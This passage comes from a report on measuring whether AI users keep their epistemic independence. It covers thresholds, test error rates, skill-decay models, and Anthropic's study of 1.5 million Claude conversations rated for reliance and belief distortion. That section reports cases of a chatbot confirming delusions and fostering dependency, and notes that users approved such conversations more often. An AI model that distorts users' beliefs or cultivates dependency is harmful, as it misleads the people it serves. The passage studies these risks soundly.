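Suppose AI users in a sample score 8 points lower without AI than comparable non-users, and the people in charge have decided to tolerate a loss of up to 7. If the plausible range for the true loss is 5 to 11, the result is inconclusive, because the true loss could be within the limit or well over it.

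Halving the width of the range requires testing four times as many people. The table is based on an assumed standard deviation of 15 points for individual scores.

| People in each group | Estimated loss | Plausible range | Compared with a tolerated loss of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 8 | 5 to 11 | Inconclusive |
| 770 | 8 | 6.5 to 9.5 | Inconclusive |
| 3,070 | 8 | 7.25 to 8.75 | Too large |
| 770 | 5 | 3.5 to 6.5 | Acceptable |

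If the estimate stayed at 8, the researchers would need more than 1,700 people in each group to put the whole range above 7. A larger study might also move the estimate, as in the bottom row. If the true loss were 7.1, they would need more than 170,000 in each group, but the answer would hardly matter, because a loss of 7.1 does almost the same harm as one of 6.9.

Inconclusive results will be common, so the people who set a threshold should decide beforehand how to handle them. For hospital nurses, it would be reasonable to require evidence that the loss is below 7, and to arrange extra training until there is such evidence. For people who use a chatbot to choose films, it would be reasonable to act only on evidence that the loss is above the limit. A body that wants both an alert level and an action level can use both ends of the range, investigating further when the upper end is above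 7, as an upper end of 11 is, and acting when the lower end is also above 7.

### Why most of the people a test flags may be fine

When few people in a group have lost their epistemic independence, a threshold for individuals can flag more people who still have it than people who have lost it. Suppose that 50 people in a group of 1,000 have lost their independence, and a test catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. The test correctly flags 40 people, misses 10, and wrongly flags 95. Only about 30% of the 135 people flagged have lost their independence.

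The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common the loss is, even though the test is the same in every row of the table.

| People per 1,000 who have lost independence | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) acknowledges this problem in detecting rare signs of distress. It compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment has the same weakness. If its system wrongly flagged just 0.15% of the other users, false alarms would be about as common as real cases.

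Retesting the 135 people who failed the first test reduces false alarms. If the two tests' errors are independent, the second test flags 32 of the 40 real cases and about 10 of the 95 others, so roughly 77% of the people who fail both tests have lost their epistemic independence. But 18 of the 50 real cases pass at least one test and are missed. People may also fail both tests for the same innocent reason, such as dyslexia or poor eyesight, in which case the second test would remove fewer false alarms.

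The same test can still measure the group. If testers know its error rates, they can work back from the share of people flagged:

share who have lost independence = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of real cases caught − false-alarm rate)

With 13.5% flagged, this gives (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 5%, which is correct even though most of the flags are wrong. In a sample of 1,000 people, chance could put the estimate anywhere from about 2% to 8%. With 10,000, it would usually be within one percentage point of the true figure.

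A small mistake in the test's assumed error rates can change the estimate a lot. When 13.5% of people are flagged, a false-alarm rate of 10% (the share of independent people wrongly flagged) implies that about 5% have lost their independence, while a rate of 12% implies only about 2%. Changes over time are safer to interpret, provided that the error rates stay the same. If the share flagged rises from 13.5% to 17%, the estimated loss rises by about five percentage points with either false-alarm rate.

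An indicator with known error rates can therefore be used to judge a population even when most of its flags are wrong. Judging a person by it is fair only if the loss is common enough in her group for most flags to be correct, or if a wrong flag does her very little harm. For example, offering all 135 flagged people a free lesson in finding sources would waste 95 lessons, but barring them all from signing letters would wrongly punish 95 people.

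### Thresholds for different stakes and different groups

A 7-point fall in the share of wrong AI answers that people notice can be trivial or serious, depending on what each missed error costs. If a group receives 10,000 wrong answers in a year, it will miss another 700. At £25 per error, the extra harm is £17,500. If the errors concern drug doses and cost £2,000 each, it is £1.4 million. The tolerated loss should therefore shrink as the cost of a mistake rises.

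The right threshold also depends on whether it applies to a citizen, a profession, an institution or a society, because each can make up for weaknesses in different ways. The thresholds in the table are invented.

| Who | Possible threshold | What happens below it |
|---|---|---|
| A citizen | Can find the leaflet for her own medicine, with any help she normally has | Her library or clinic offers to show her |
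| A profession | Hospital nurses notice 95% of seeded dose errors | The hospital arranges more training and a second check of doses |
| An institution | A council can send deadline letters within two working days of losing its AI | It trains a second clerk or keeps a printed guide |
| A society | 70% of adults can trace a health claim to a trustworthy source | The government looks for the cause and funds lessons or open sources |

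Thresholds should be lowest for citizens, because they can ask a pharmacist or a neighbour and usually bear the consequences themselves. They should be higher for nurses, whose patients can't choose who checks the dose. An institution needs more than one employee who keeps a skill, since people fall ill and resign, but it doesn't need every employee to keep it. Many people in a society can go without checking anything, as long as enough others would notice and publicise an error and the sources they need still exist.

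### Leaving time to recover

If skills take time to restore, a threshold set at the point where recovery becomes hard comes too late. People go on losing skill while researchers analyse a survey and officials argue about it. A sensible alert level is therefore

point where recovery becomes hard + yearly loss × years of delay + margin of error

Suppose that recovery becomes hard when a group's average falls to 50, the average falls by 4 points a year, and the survey could be wrong by 3 points. A yearly survey may miss a fall for a year, analysis and a decision take six months, and lessons take another year to work, so the total delay could be 2.5 years. The alert level should be 50 + 4 × 2.5 + 3, or 63. The action level has to allow for only the year that lessons take to work, so it can be 50 + 4 × 1 + 3, or 57.

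Nobody knows where the first number lies for the skills that matter to independence. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, tried to calculate something like it with a model of how people hand work to AI and lose the skill to do it. Skill, *H*, and the share of work that people delegate, *D*, both run from 0 to 1. Skill changes at the rate

α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part is learning, which happens at speed α. People learn faster when they already have some skill and still do some of the work. A small constant, ε = 0.01, allows people to learn even when they start with no skill. The second part is forgetting, which happens at speed β and increases with delegation. People delegate more as the AI becomes better than they are. In the simulations, average skill stayed above 0.80 while the AI's capability was below 0.80 of an expert's. Skill fell to 0.59 when the AI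 reached 0.85, and to 0.16 when it reached 0.90.

The collapse at 0.85 shouldn't be used as a threshold. Park and colleagues estimated the speed of forgetting in each field from a single result, such as the Polish colonoscopy study or the GPS follow-up of 13 drivers. They also fitted the model to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, using internet access as a proxy for delegation, although much else changed in those schools between 2003 and 2022. By their calculation, GPT-4 had already passed the critical level in March 2023.

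The paper describes the loss of skill as nearly irreversible even after the AI is gone, but its equation gives a milder result. If people went back to doing all the work themselves, a group starting with no skill would take a little over four times as long to reach a skill level of 0.8 as a group starting at 0.5. This slower recovery is a good reason to step in early.

There is little evidence on recovery in real people. The MIT news study and the Norwegian colonoscopy study suggest that short dips pass quickly, and Margondai and colleagues' point about fast relearning is also encouraging. But neither study followed a group from a proven loss back to its old level, so nobody knows how long people take to recover from years of disuse.

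Organisations may recover more slowly than individuals, because they also lose teachers, manuals and staff who remember how the work used to be done. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous participant warned that over-reliance grows unnoticed and is extremely hard to reverse once it becomes part of an institution. This is one person's opinion, but it could happen at Colin's council. If his colleagues who know the regulations retire, nobody there will be able to teach him. Kasneci and Kasneci add that excessive reliance may first be noticed in a serious case rather than in routine use, which is another reason to test before anything goes wrong.

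*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) summarises a model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar in which people who work something out for themselves also add a little to shared knowledge. If AI gives them the private benefit without the effort, a society's shared knowledge can decline until it settles at a low level. The paper objects that this outcome depends on how readily people cut their effort when AI helps, which nobody has measured, and that the model assumes AI can't produce general knowledge itself. The model is a reason to monitor whether people still publish and correct sources, but it can't be used to set an alert level.

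### Objections to thresholds

Adults may reasonably resent a test of whether they think for themselves. Many prefer a chatbot to a library, and Sharma and colleagues don't count that preference as dependency as long as other resources remain available and working. Parents have conflicting views about what children need. In Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, 49% of parents whose children used chatbots worried that their children might become lazy or leave their thinking to AI, while 77% valued how chatbots encouraged independent learning.

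Paternalism is a strong objection to any rule that limits how much adults may use AI for their own purposes, but a much weaker one to a threshold that only triggers research, free lessons or demands on the AI company. Relying on AI can also harm other people. Residents lose their right to object when a clerk trusts a wrong deadline from an AI, and a group judges worse when too many of its members copy one source. These harms are good reasons to set binding thresholds for clerks and nurses at work, but not to test the public.

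Thresholds could do the most harm to the people who benefit most from AI. A blind man may use a chatbot to read his letters, and a woman who reads little English may use one to understand her daughter's prescription. Both could fail an unaided test without having lost any skill, and an employer might use the result against them. Regulators have already faced this conflict. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports that China's rules forbid chatbots from inducing emotional dependency but encourage companionship services for elderly people and support for people with special needs.

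A person can be epistemically independent and still use help, so the blind man should take the test with a screen reader, a different AI system or a person to read to him. The threshold can also apply to the service he relies on, for example as a limit on how long it takes to recover from a problem. He would suffer more than most people if his chatbot failed or misread a letter, and this limit would protect him without requiring him to prove anything. Testers should still consult disabled people, since a designer who has never needed a screen reader will probably miss some of the obstacles.

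Critics can fairly call the thresholds arbitrary. US merger guidelines defined a highly concentrated market as one scoring above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index until 2010, above 2,500 from 2010 to 2023, and above 1,800 again since then. Experts also disagree about individual cases. The clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations for OpenAI agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

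Thresholds for these indicators are arbitrary in the way speed limits are. A car at 31 miles per hour is barely more dangerous than one at 30, but drivers and police need to know where the limit is. A threshold can be useful without marking a natural boundary if the people who chose it state their reasons, publish the uncertainty and revise it when better evidence arrives. The number can be less precise when the consequences are milder. An arbitrary alert level is easy to defend because it leads only to a closer look, but an arbitrary pass mark that can lose someone her job is hard to defend.

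The most serious practical objection to thresholds is that people and companies game them. A council could reach a pass rate of 90% by excluding its weakest clerks from the test. A chatbot company could avoid a reminder due after two hours by ending each session a minute early. Companies may also write the test themselves. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026), who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, complains that AI companies choose the method and even define the harmful behaviour in their own evaluations. OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 followed the company's policy in 97% of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, up from 50%. OpenAI wrote both the policy and the test, which measured the model's replies and not whether users became less dependent.

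Regulators can reduce gaming by having outsiders choose the participants and questions, changing the questions each time, and keeping some of them secret. Attaching no reward or penalty to the alert level also helps, because it gives managers less reason to hide a low score. These measures don't eliminate gaming, and an indicator that has been a target for several years is probably less reliable than it was at the start.

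## Running the measures together and reading the results

No single method supplies all the scores that need to be compared with a threshold, because the methods that reach the most people reveal little about what each person can do. *RelianceScope* (2026), a framework for studying how students use chatbots, describes this trade-off in education. Studies of chat logs can be large but can't show what students do with the answers, while studies that also record students' work tend to be small. Its own method collects both students' chats and their edits to their work. A programme to measure epistemic independence can also combine methods, as long as some people take part in all of them.

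### A programme step by step

The organisers begin by choosing a population and the questions that matter to it. For adults in one country, these might concern medicines, benefits, schools and voting. They could ask a few hundred people what they have looked up recently, then have pharmacists and librarians pick the questions where a wrong answer would do harm.

Researchers also need a baseline before AI use spreads further. Suppose they test 3,000 adults this year, and 1,200 of them don't use chatbots. If 240 of the 1,200 start within a year, a second test can compare them with the 960 who didn't. If scores vary as much as in the earlier examples, the comparison would measure a loss to within about two points either way. The first test would also show whether the 240 were already worse at finding things out, which most studies of GPS couldn't rule out.

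The organisers then collect three kinds of data each year. The numbers of people are invented.

| Part | Who takes part | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 10,000 adults | Where they went for their last ten look-ups, and where else they could go | Whatever people forget or don't notice |
| Browsing panel | 1,000 of them, with their consent | Whether they open sources after an AI answer | Phone calls, books, conversations |
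| Half-hour unaided test | 3,000 of them | Whether they can trace sources and spot seeded errors without AI | What they do when nobody is testing them |

Because the panel and the test draw on the survey's respondents, the organisers can compare each person's results across all three. They can see whether people who say they check actually open sources, and whether people who open sources notice errors.

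The survey should ask how often people turn to a chatbot and whether that has changed. Young adults' answers in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) suggested that both may be better signs of dependence than session length. The study also found that scores on existing AI dependence questionnaires didn't match how dependent the participants said they were. Either the questionnaires are poor or people misjudge their own dependence, and only a test of what they can do would help show which.

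Before collecting any data, the organisers publish the method, including whom they will exclude and what result would count as a loss. The exclusion rule in Liu and colleagues' first trial with fractions removed far more people from the comparison group than from the AI group. If researchers publish such a rule in advance, critics can object before anyone knows which group it favours. But the test questions should stay secret until the test is over.

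### Who holds the data

AI companies hold by far the largest records of how people use chatbots, and outsiders can get this kind of data in three main ways.

Users can donate their conversations. *From Reliance to Overreliance* used chats from people who talk to the companion apps Replika and Character.AI. Of 303 users who had answered a survey, 167 agreed to donate, and 130 gave more than fragments. The researchers ran AI models on their own machines to analyse the chats, so no conversation went to an outside company, and they reworded the passages they quoted.

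People can also agree in advance to share their chats. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) describes WildChat, a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations shared this way between April 2023 and May 2024. It includes a scrambled version of each user's internet address, which researchers can use to follow the same person over time, but several people can share an address. Before linking chats in a later, larger version, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) removed 677,000 conversations that probably came from shared networks, and it still treated results about individual users with caution.

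The company can also analyse the records itself and publish only totals, leaving out any group small enough to identify someone. This protects users best, but outsiders have to trust the company. They could reduce the need for trust by writing the rating instructions themselves and adding some test conversations whose correct ratings they already know.

### How Anthropic rated 1.5 million conversations

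The study by Sharma and colleagues is an example of a company analysing its own records. The researchers randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from the consumer version of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded those in which the user's autonomy was hardly at stake, such as help with code. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining 110,233 on seven scales from "none" to "severe". Three scales covered the risk that the conversation would distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, and the other four covered conditions that might increase that risk, including reliance on the AI. Software then grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so the researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's chats.

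The reliance and dependency scale is the most relevant to epistemic independence. The examples in the table come from the rating instructions, and the rates come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Rating | What the user's messages indicate | Example | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | AI is one tool among many, and the user manages normally without it | Someone preparing to ask for a pay rise | About 99% |
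| Mild | The user checks with AI by habit or feels uneasy without it, but still copes | A medical student who finds it odd to revise alone | 1 in 150 |
| Moderate | The user has difficulty without AI, is distressed when it is unavailable, and takes most problems to it | A parent who consults it after every row with a teenage daughter | 1 in 450 to 500 |
| Severe | The user can't function without AI and has little or no other support | Someone who can't choose lunch without asking | 1 in 2,500 |

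The rating instructions told Claude Opus 4.5 to focus on the question "What happens when the AI is unavailable?" An unaided test measures this directly, whereas the model had to infer the answer from what users happened to write. If a user asked for a planning deadline and thanked the chatbot, the conversation would be rated "none".

Some of the conversations rated moderate suggest a loss of epistemic independence. One group of users asked Claude before eating, taking medicines or seeking care, often several times a day. Most still had some contact with doctors but put off consulting them because Claude answered at once. About a quarter of all conversations with moderate or severe reliance came from people who seemed to have no working support from anyone else.

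Severe risks of distortion were also rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for the user's beliefs, about 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. A conversation carried a severe risk to beliefs if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and in fewer than 1% of those on software. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk to beliefs.

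The ratings are only roughly accurate. One person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time. It was within one level 96% of the time, but the scales have only four levels. A rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". In a separate check, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly discarded about 12% of the conversations that the larger model rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. At rates as low as 1 in 2,500, false alarms could matter as much as missed cases.

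### The rise over time and the higher approval

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in conversations where users had given Claude a thumbs up or thumbs down. This feedback sends the company the whole conversation, which it keeps for longer. The researchers scored more than 500,000 of these conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Moderate and severe scores became more common, especially from about June 2025, but stayed below 10% of the conversations. Vulnerability rose most, and reliance rose more slowly.

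Part of the rise came from people giving feedback on more conversations about risky subjects such as mental health. But the rates also rose within those subjects, so the change of subject can't explain all of it. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. As models improved, users may also have sent fewer complaints about simple failures, which would make the worrying conversations a larger share of the remaining feedback. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it built up over months, whereas a new model alone would probably have caused a sudden jump. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any one cause. Since people choose which conversations to rate, the rise is weak evidence that Claude's users in general became more dependent.

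In the same feedback, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting users' beliefs, judgments or actions got a thumbs up more often than average. Approval was below average when users had apparently acted on Claude's advice against their own values, and many of them said they regretted it. Users who had apparently adopted a false belief still gave above-average approval, probably because they didn't know it was false.

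These ratings apply to whole conversations, so nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. They are still a good reason not to use satisfaction as a measure of independence. They also matter for how chatbots are built, because companies train them partly on people's preferences. Sharma and colleagues used 360 invented conversations to test a model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing the answers this model preferred barely changed the share of worrying answers.

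### What single conversations cannot show

The study rated each conversation separately, so its rates don't show how many people are dependent. Suppose 10 of 1,000 users, or 1%, are dependent and have 50 conversations a week each, while the others have five. About 9% of the week's conversations will show dependence if those 10 users show it every time, but only about 0.2% will if each shows it once.

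A single conversation also can't show what the user did next, or whether she could once have managed alone. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews and studies that follow users across several conversations. It would help even more if members of a browsing panel let the company share their dependence ratings with researchers, who could then check whether people rated as dependent also do worse without AI.

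Anthropic, which makes Claude, paid for much of this work, Claude rated its own conversations, and only Anthropic can repeat the analysis on the same data. The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning accepted Sharma and colleagues' paper, but its reviewers could not check the conversations. Anthropic had an interest in finding few problems, although it published some unflattering results, such as the higher approval for worrying conversations. Two of the four authors work elsewhere, and both co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so they may have been inclined to find problems. The researchers have published their rating instructions, so a rival company could use them on its own chatbot.

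### What public trackers count

*Tracking AI Influence*, a public website inspired by *Gradual Disempowerment*, gathers indicators of AI's influence on society and related news. It focuses on AI taking over human roles in work, creativity, government, companionship and decision-making. The yearly surveys by the Reuters Institute, Ofcom and Pew mostly measure how many people use AI and what they use it for.

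A tracker of this kind can show AI spreading into a new area, but not whether the people there could still do without it. *I started with a workplace question*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for indicators that would come closer to showing this, covering how often AI shapes important decisions and how much influence people keep over them. Trackers could start by publishing the share of adults who can trace a health claim to a trustworthy source next to the share who ask chatbots about their health.

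### Why four readings are better than one index

Suppose three councils, each with several hundred clerks, run the programme on questions about planning deadlines. All the figures are invented.

| Reading | Council A | Council B | Council C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers per clerk per week | 40 | 3 | 40 |
| Reach: claims traced to the source without AI | 85% | 80% | 60% |
| Selective checking | 65 points | 0 points | 5 points |
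| Effective number of channels | 2.3 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Retention ratio (last year's in brackets) | 1.00 (1.00) | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.84 (0.95) |

Council A's heavy use is benign because its clerks check the answers that are wrong or matter most, and they work as well without AI as people who never use it. They may still act on more wrong answers than Council B's clerks. If 5% of answers are wrong, each clerk in Council A gets about 104 wrong answers a year. A clerk who checks 75% of those and catches 80% of the errors they check misses about 42, compared with about 8 in Council B. This is a reason to find a more accurate chatbot or check more, but not a sign that the clerks have lost ability.

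Council B's clerks check none of the AI's answers, which does little harm while they ask so few questions. They also have other channels and can find a source when they need one. But they may keep the habit as they use AI more, and at 40 answers a week they would let through all 104 errors. A short lesson on which answers to check would be enough for now.

Council C has a real problem because its clerks rely on one channel, rarely check it, and are losing the skill they would need to notice its mistakes. Each weakness makes the others more dangerous. Before acting, the council should test the clerks again after a few days without AI, in case part of the fall in their scores is only a temporary effect of switching to work without it. If the fall remains, they need regular practice and a second source, such as a planning officer they can phone.

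An index that averaged the four readings could hide important differences. If a reading of four channels counts as 100, the index is 77 for Council A, 70 for Council B and 45 for Council C. Council A's index would also drop to 70 if its clerks took 90% of their questions to the chatbot and kept all their other habits and skills, because their effective number of channels would fall to 1.2. They would then appear no better than Council B's clerks, who check nothing. The index would also show little of the change in Council C, where the fall in the retention ratio from 0.95 to 0.84 lowers the average by less than three points.

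Officials like a single number because it is easy to report and compare. They could instead report how many of the four readings have passed their alert levels, and which ones.

### How the programme can fail

**Volunteers may differ from the public.** Fewer than half of the companion-app users in the earlier example gave usable conversations, and people who let researchers record their browsing are probably unusual too. The survey can show such differences because everyone answers the same questions before deciding whether to join the panel. If 60% of those who join know where to find an official drug leaflet but only 40% of those who refuse do, the panel will overstate the public's independence. Organisers can adjust for differences they have measured, but not for whatever else made people refuse. They could offer a random group of refusers more money to join. If those who accept do worse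 than the original volunteers, the people still missing probably would too.

**People may check more because someone is watching.** If so, they would open sources often at first and less often after a few weeks. But the rate might also drop because people have come to trust the chatbot. The organisers can tell the difference if half the panel starts in March and half in June. A drop in each half's third week suggests that people got used to being watched, while a drop in both halves during the same week of July points to something outside the study.

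A company can replace the model behind its chatbot at any time during the study, so organisers should record the version where they can and ask the chatbot the same few hundred questions every month to track its error rate. Suppose people check 30% of answers in spring and 20% in autumn. If the chatbot's error rate has fallen from 5% to 2%, they may be checking less for a good reason. If the error rate hasn't changed, they are probably becoming careless.

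**People who depend on AI may refuse unaided tests.** METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had this problem in an experiment on how much AI speeds up programmers. More and more programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR thinks this made AI look less useful than it is, and considers the results unreliable. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. If the people who depend most on AI are the likeliest to refuse an unaided test, the test would understate the loss. Organisers should therefore publish the number of refusals and ask for reasons, since some people will refuse only because AI saves them time.

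Linking smoking to lung cancer in 1950 was easier than measuring how AI affects people's ability to check things. *Can yesterday’s smoking research inform today’s shiftwork research?* quotes Wynder, one of the researchers who made the link, recalling that "there was a group that never smoked". The risks were so large that his paper included no statistical tests. Any effect of AI is likely to be much smaller, so a good comparison group matters more.

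People in the comparison group who never open a chatbot may still read AI summaries in search results and news apps. *The riddle of shiftwork and disturbed chronobiology* explores a similar mistake using the records of 647 lung cancer patients and 622 other patients from a 1950 study. It recalculates the risk of smoking as if researchers had asked only about cigarettes smoked at work. In the earlier worked example, the retention ratio was 60/68, or 0.88. If the comparison group had lost four points by reading AI summaries, the ratio would be 60/64, or 0.94, which would hide half of the eight-point loss.

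Once no non-users are left, organisers can still compare people with their own baselines, or hide AI summaries from a random half of the panel for several months. Neither method will work for a child who has had a chatbot since she learned to read and won't give it up for a study. The organisers can only set a minimum competence for her, such as finding the leaflet for her own medicine, and test whether she meets it.
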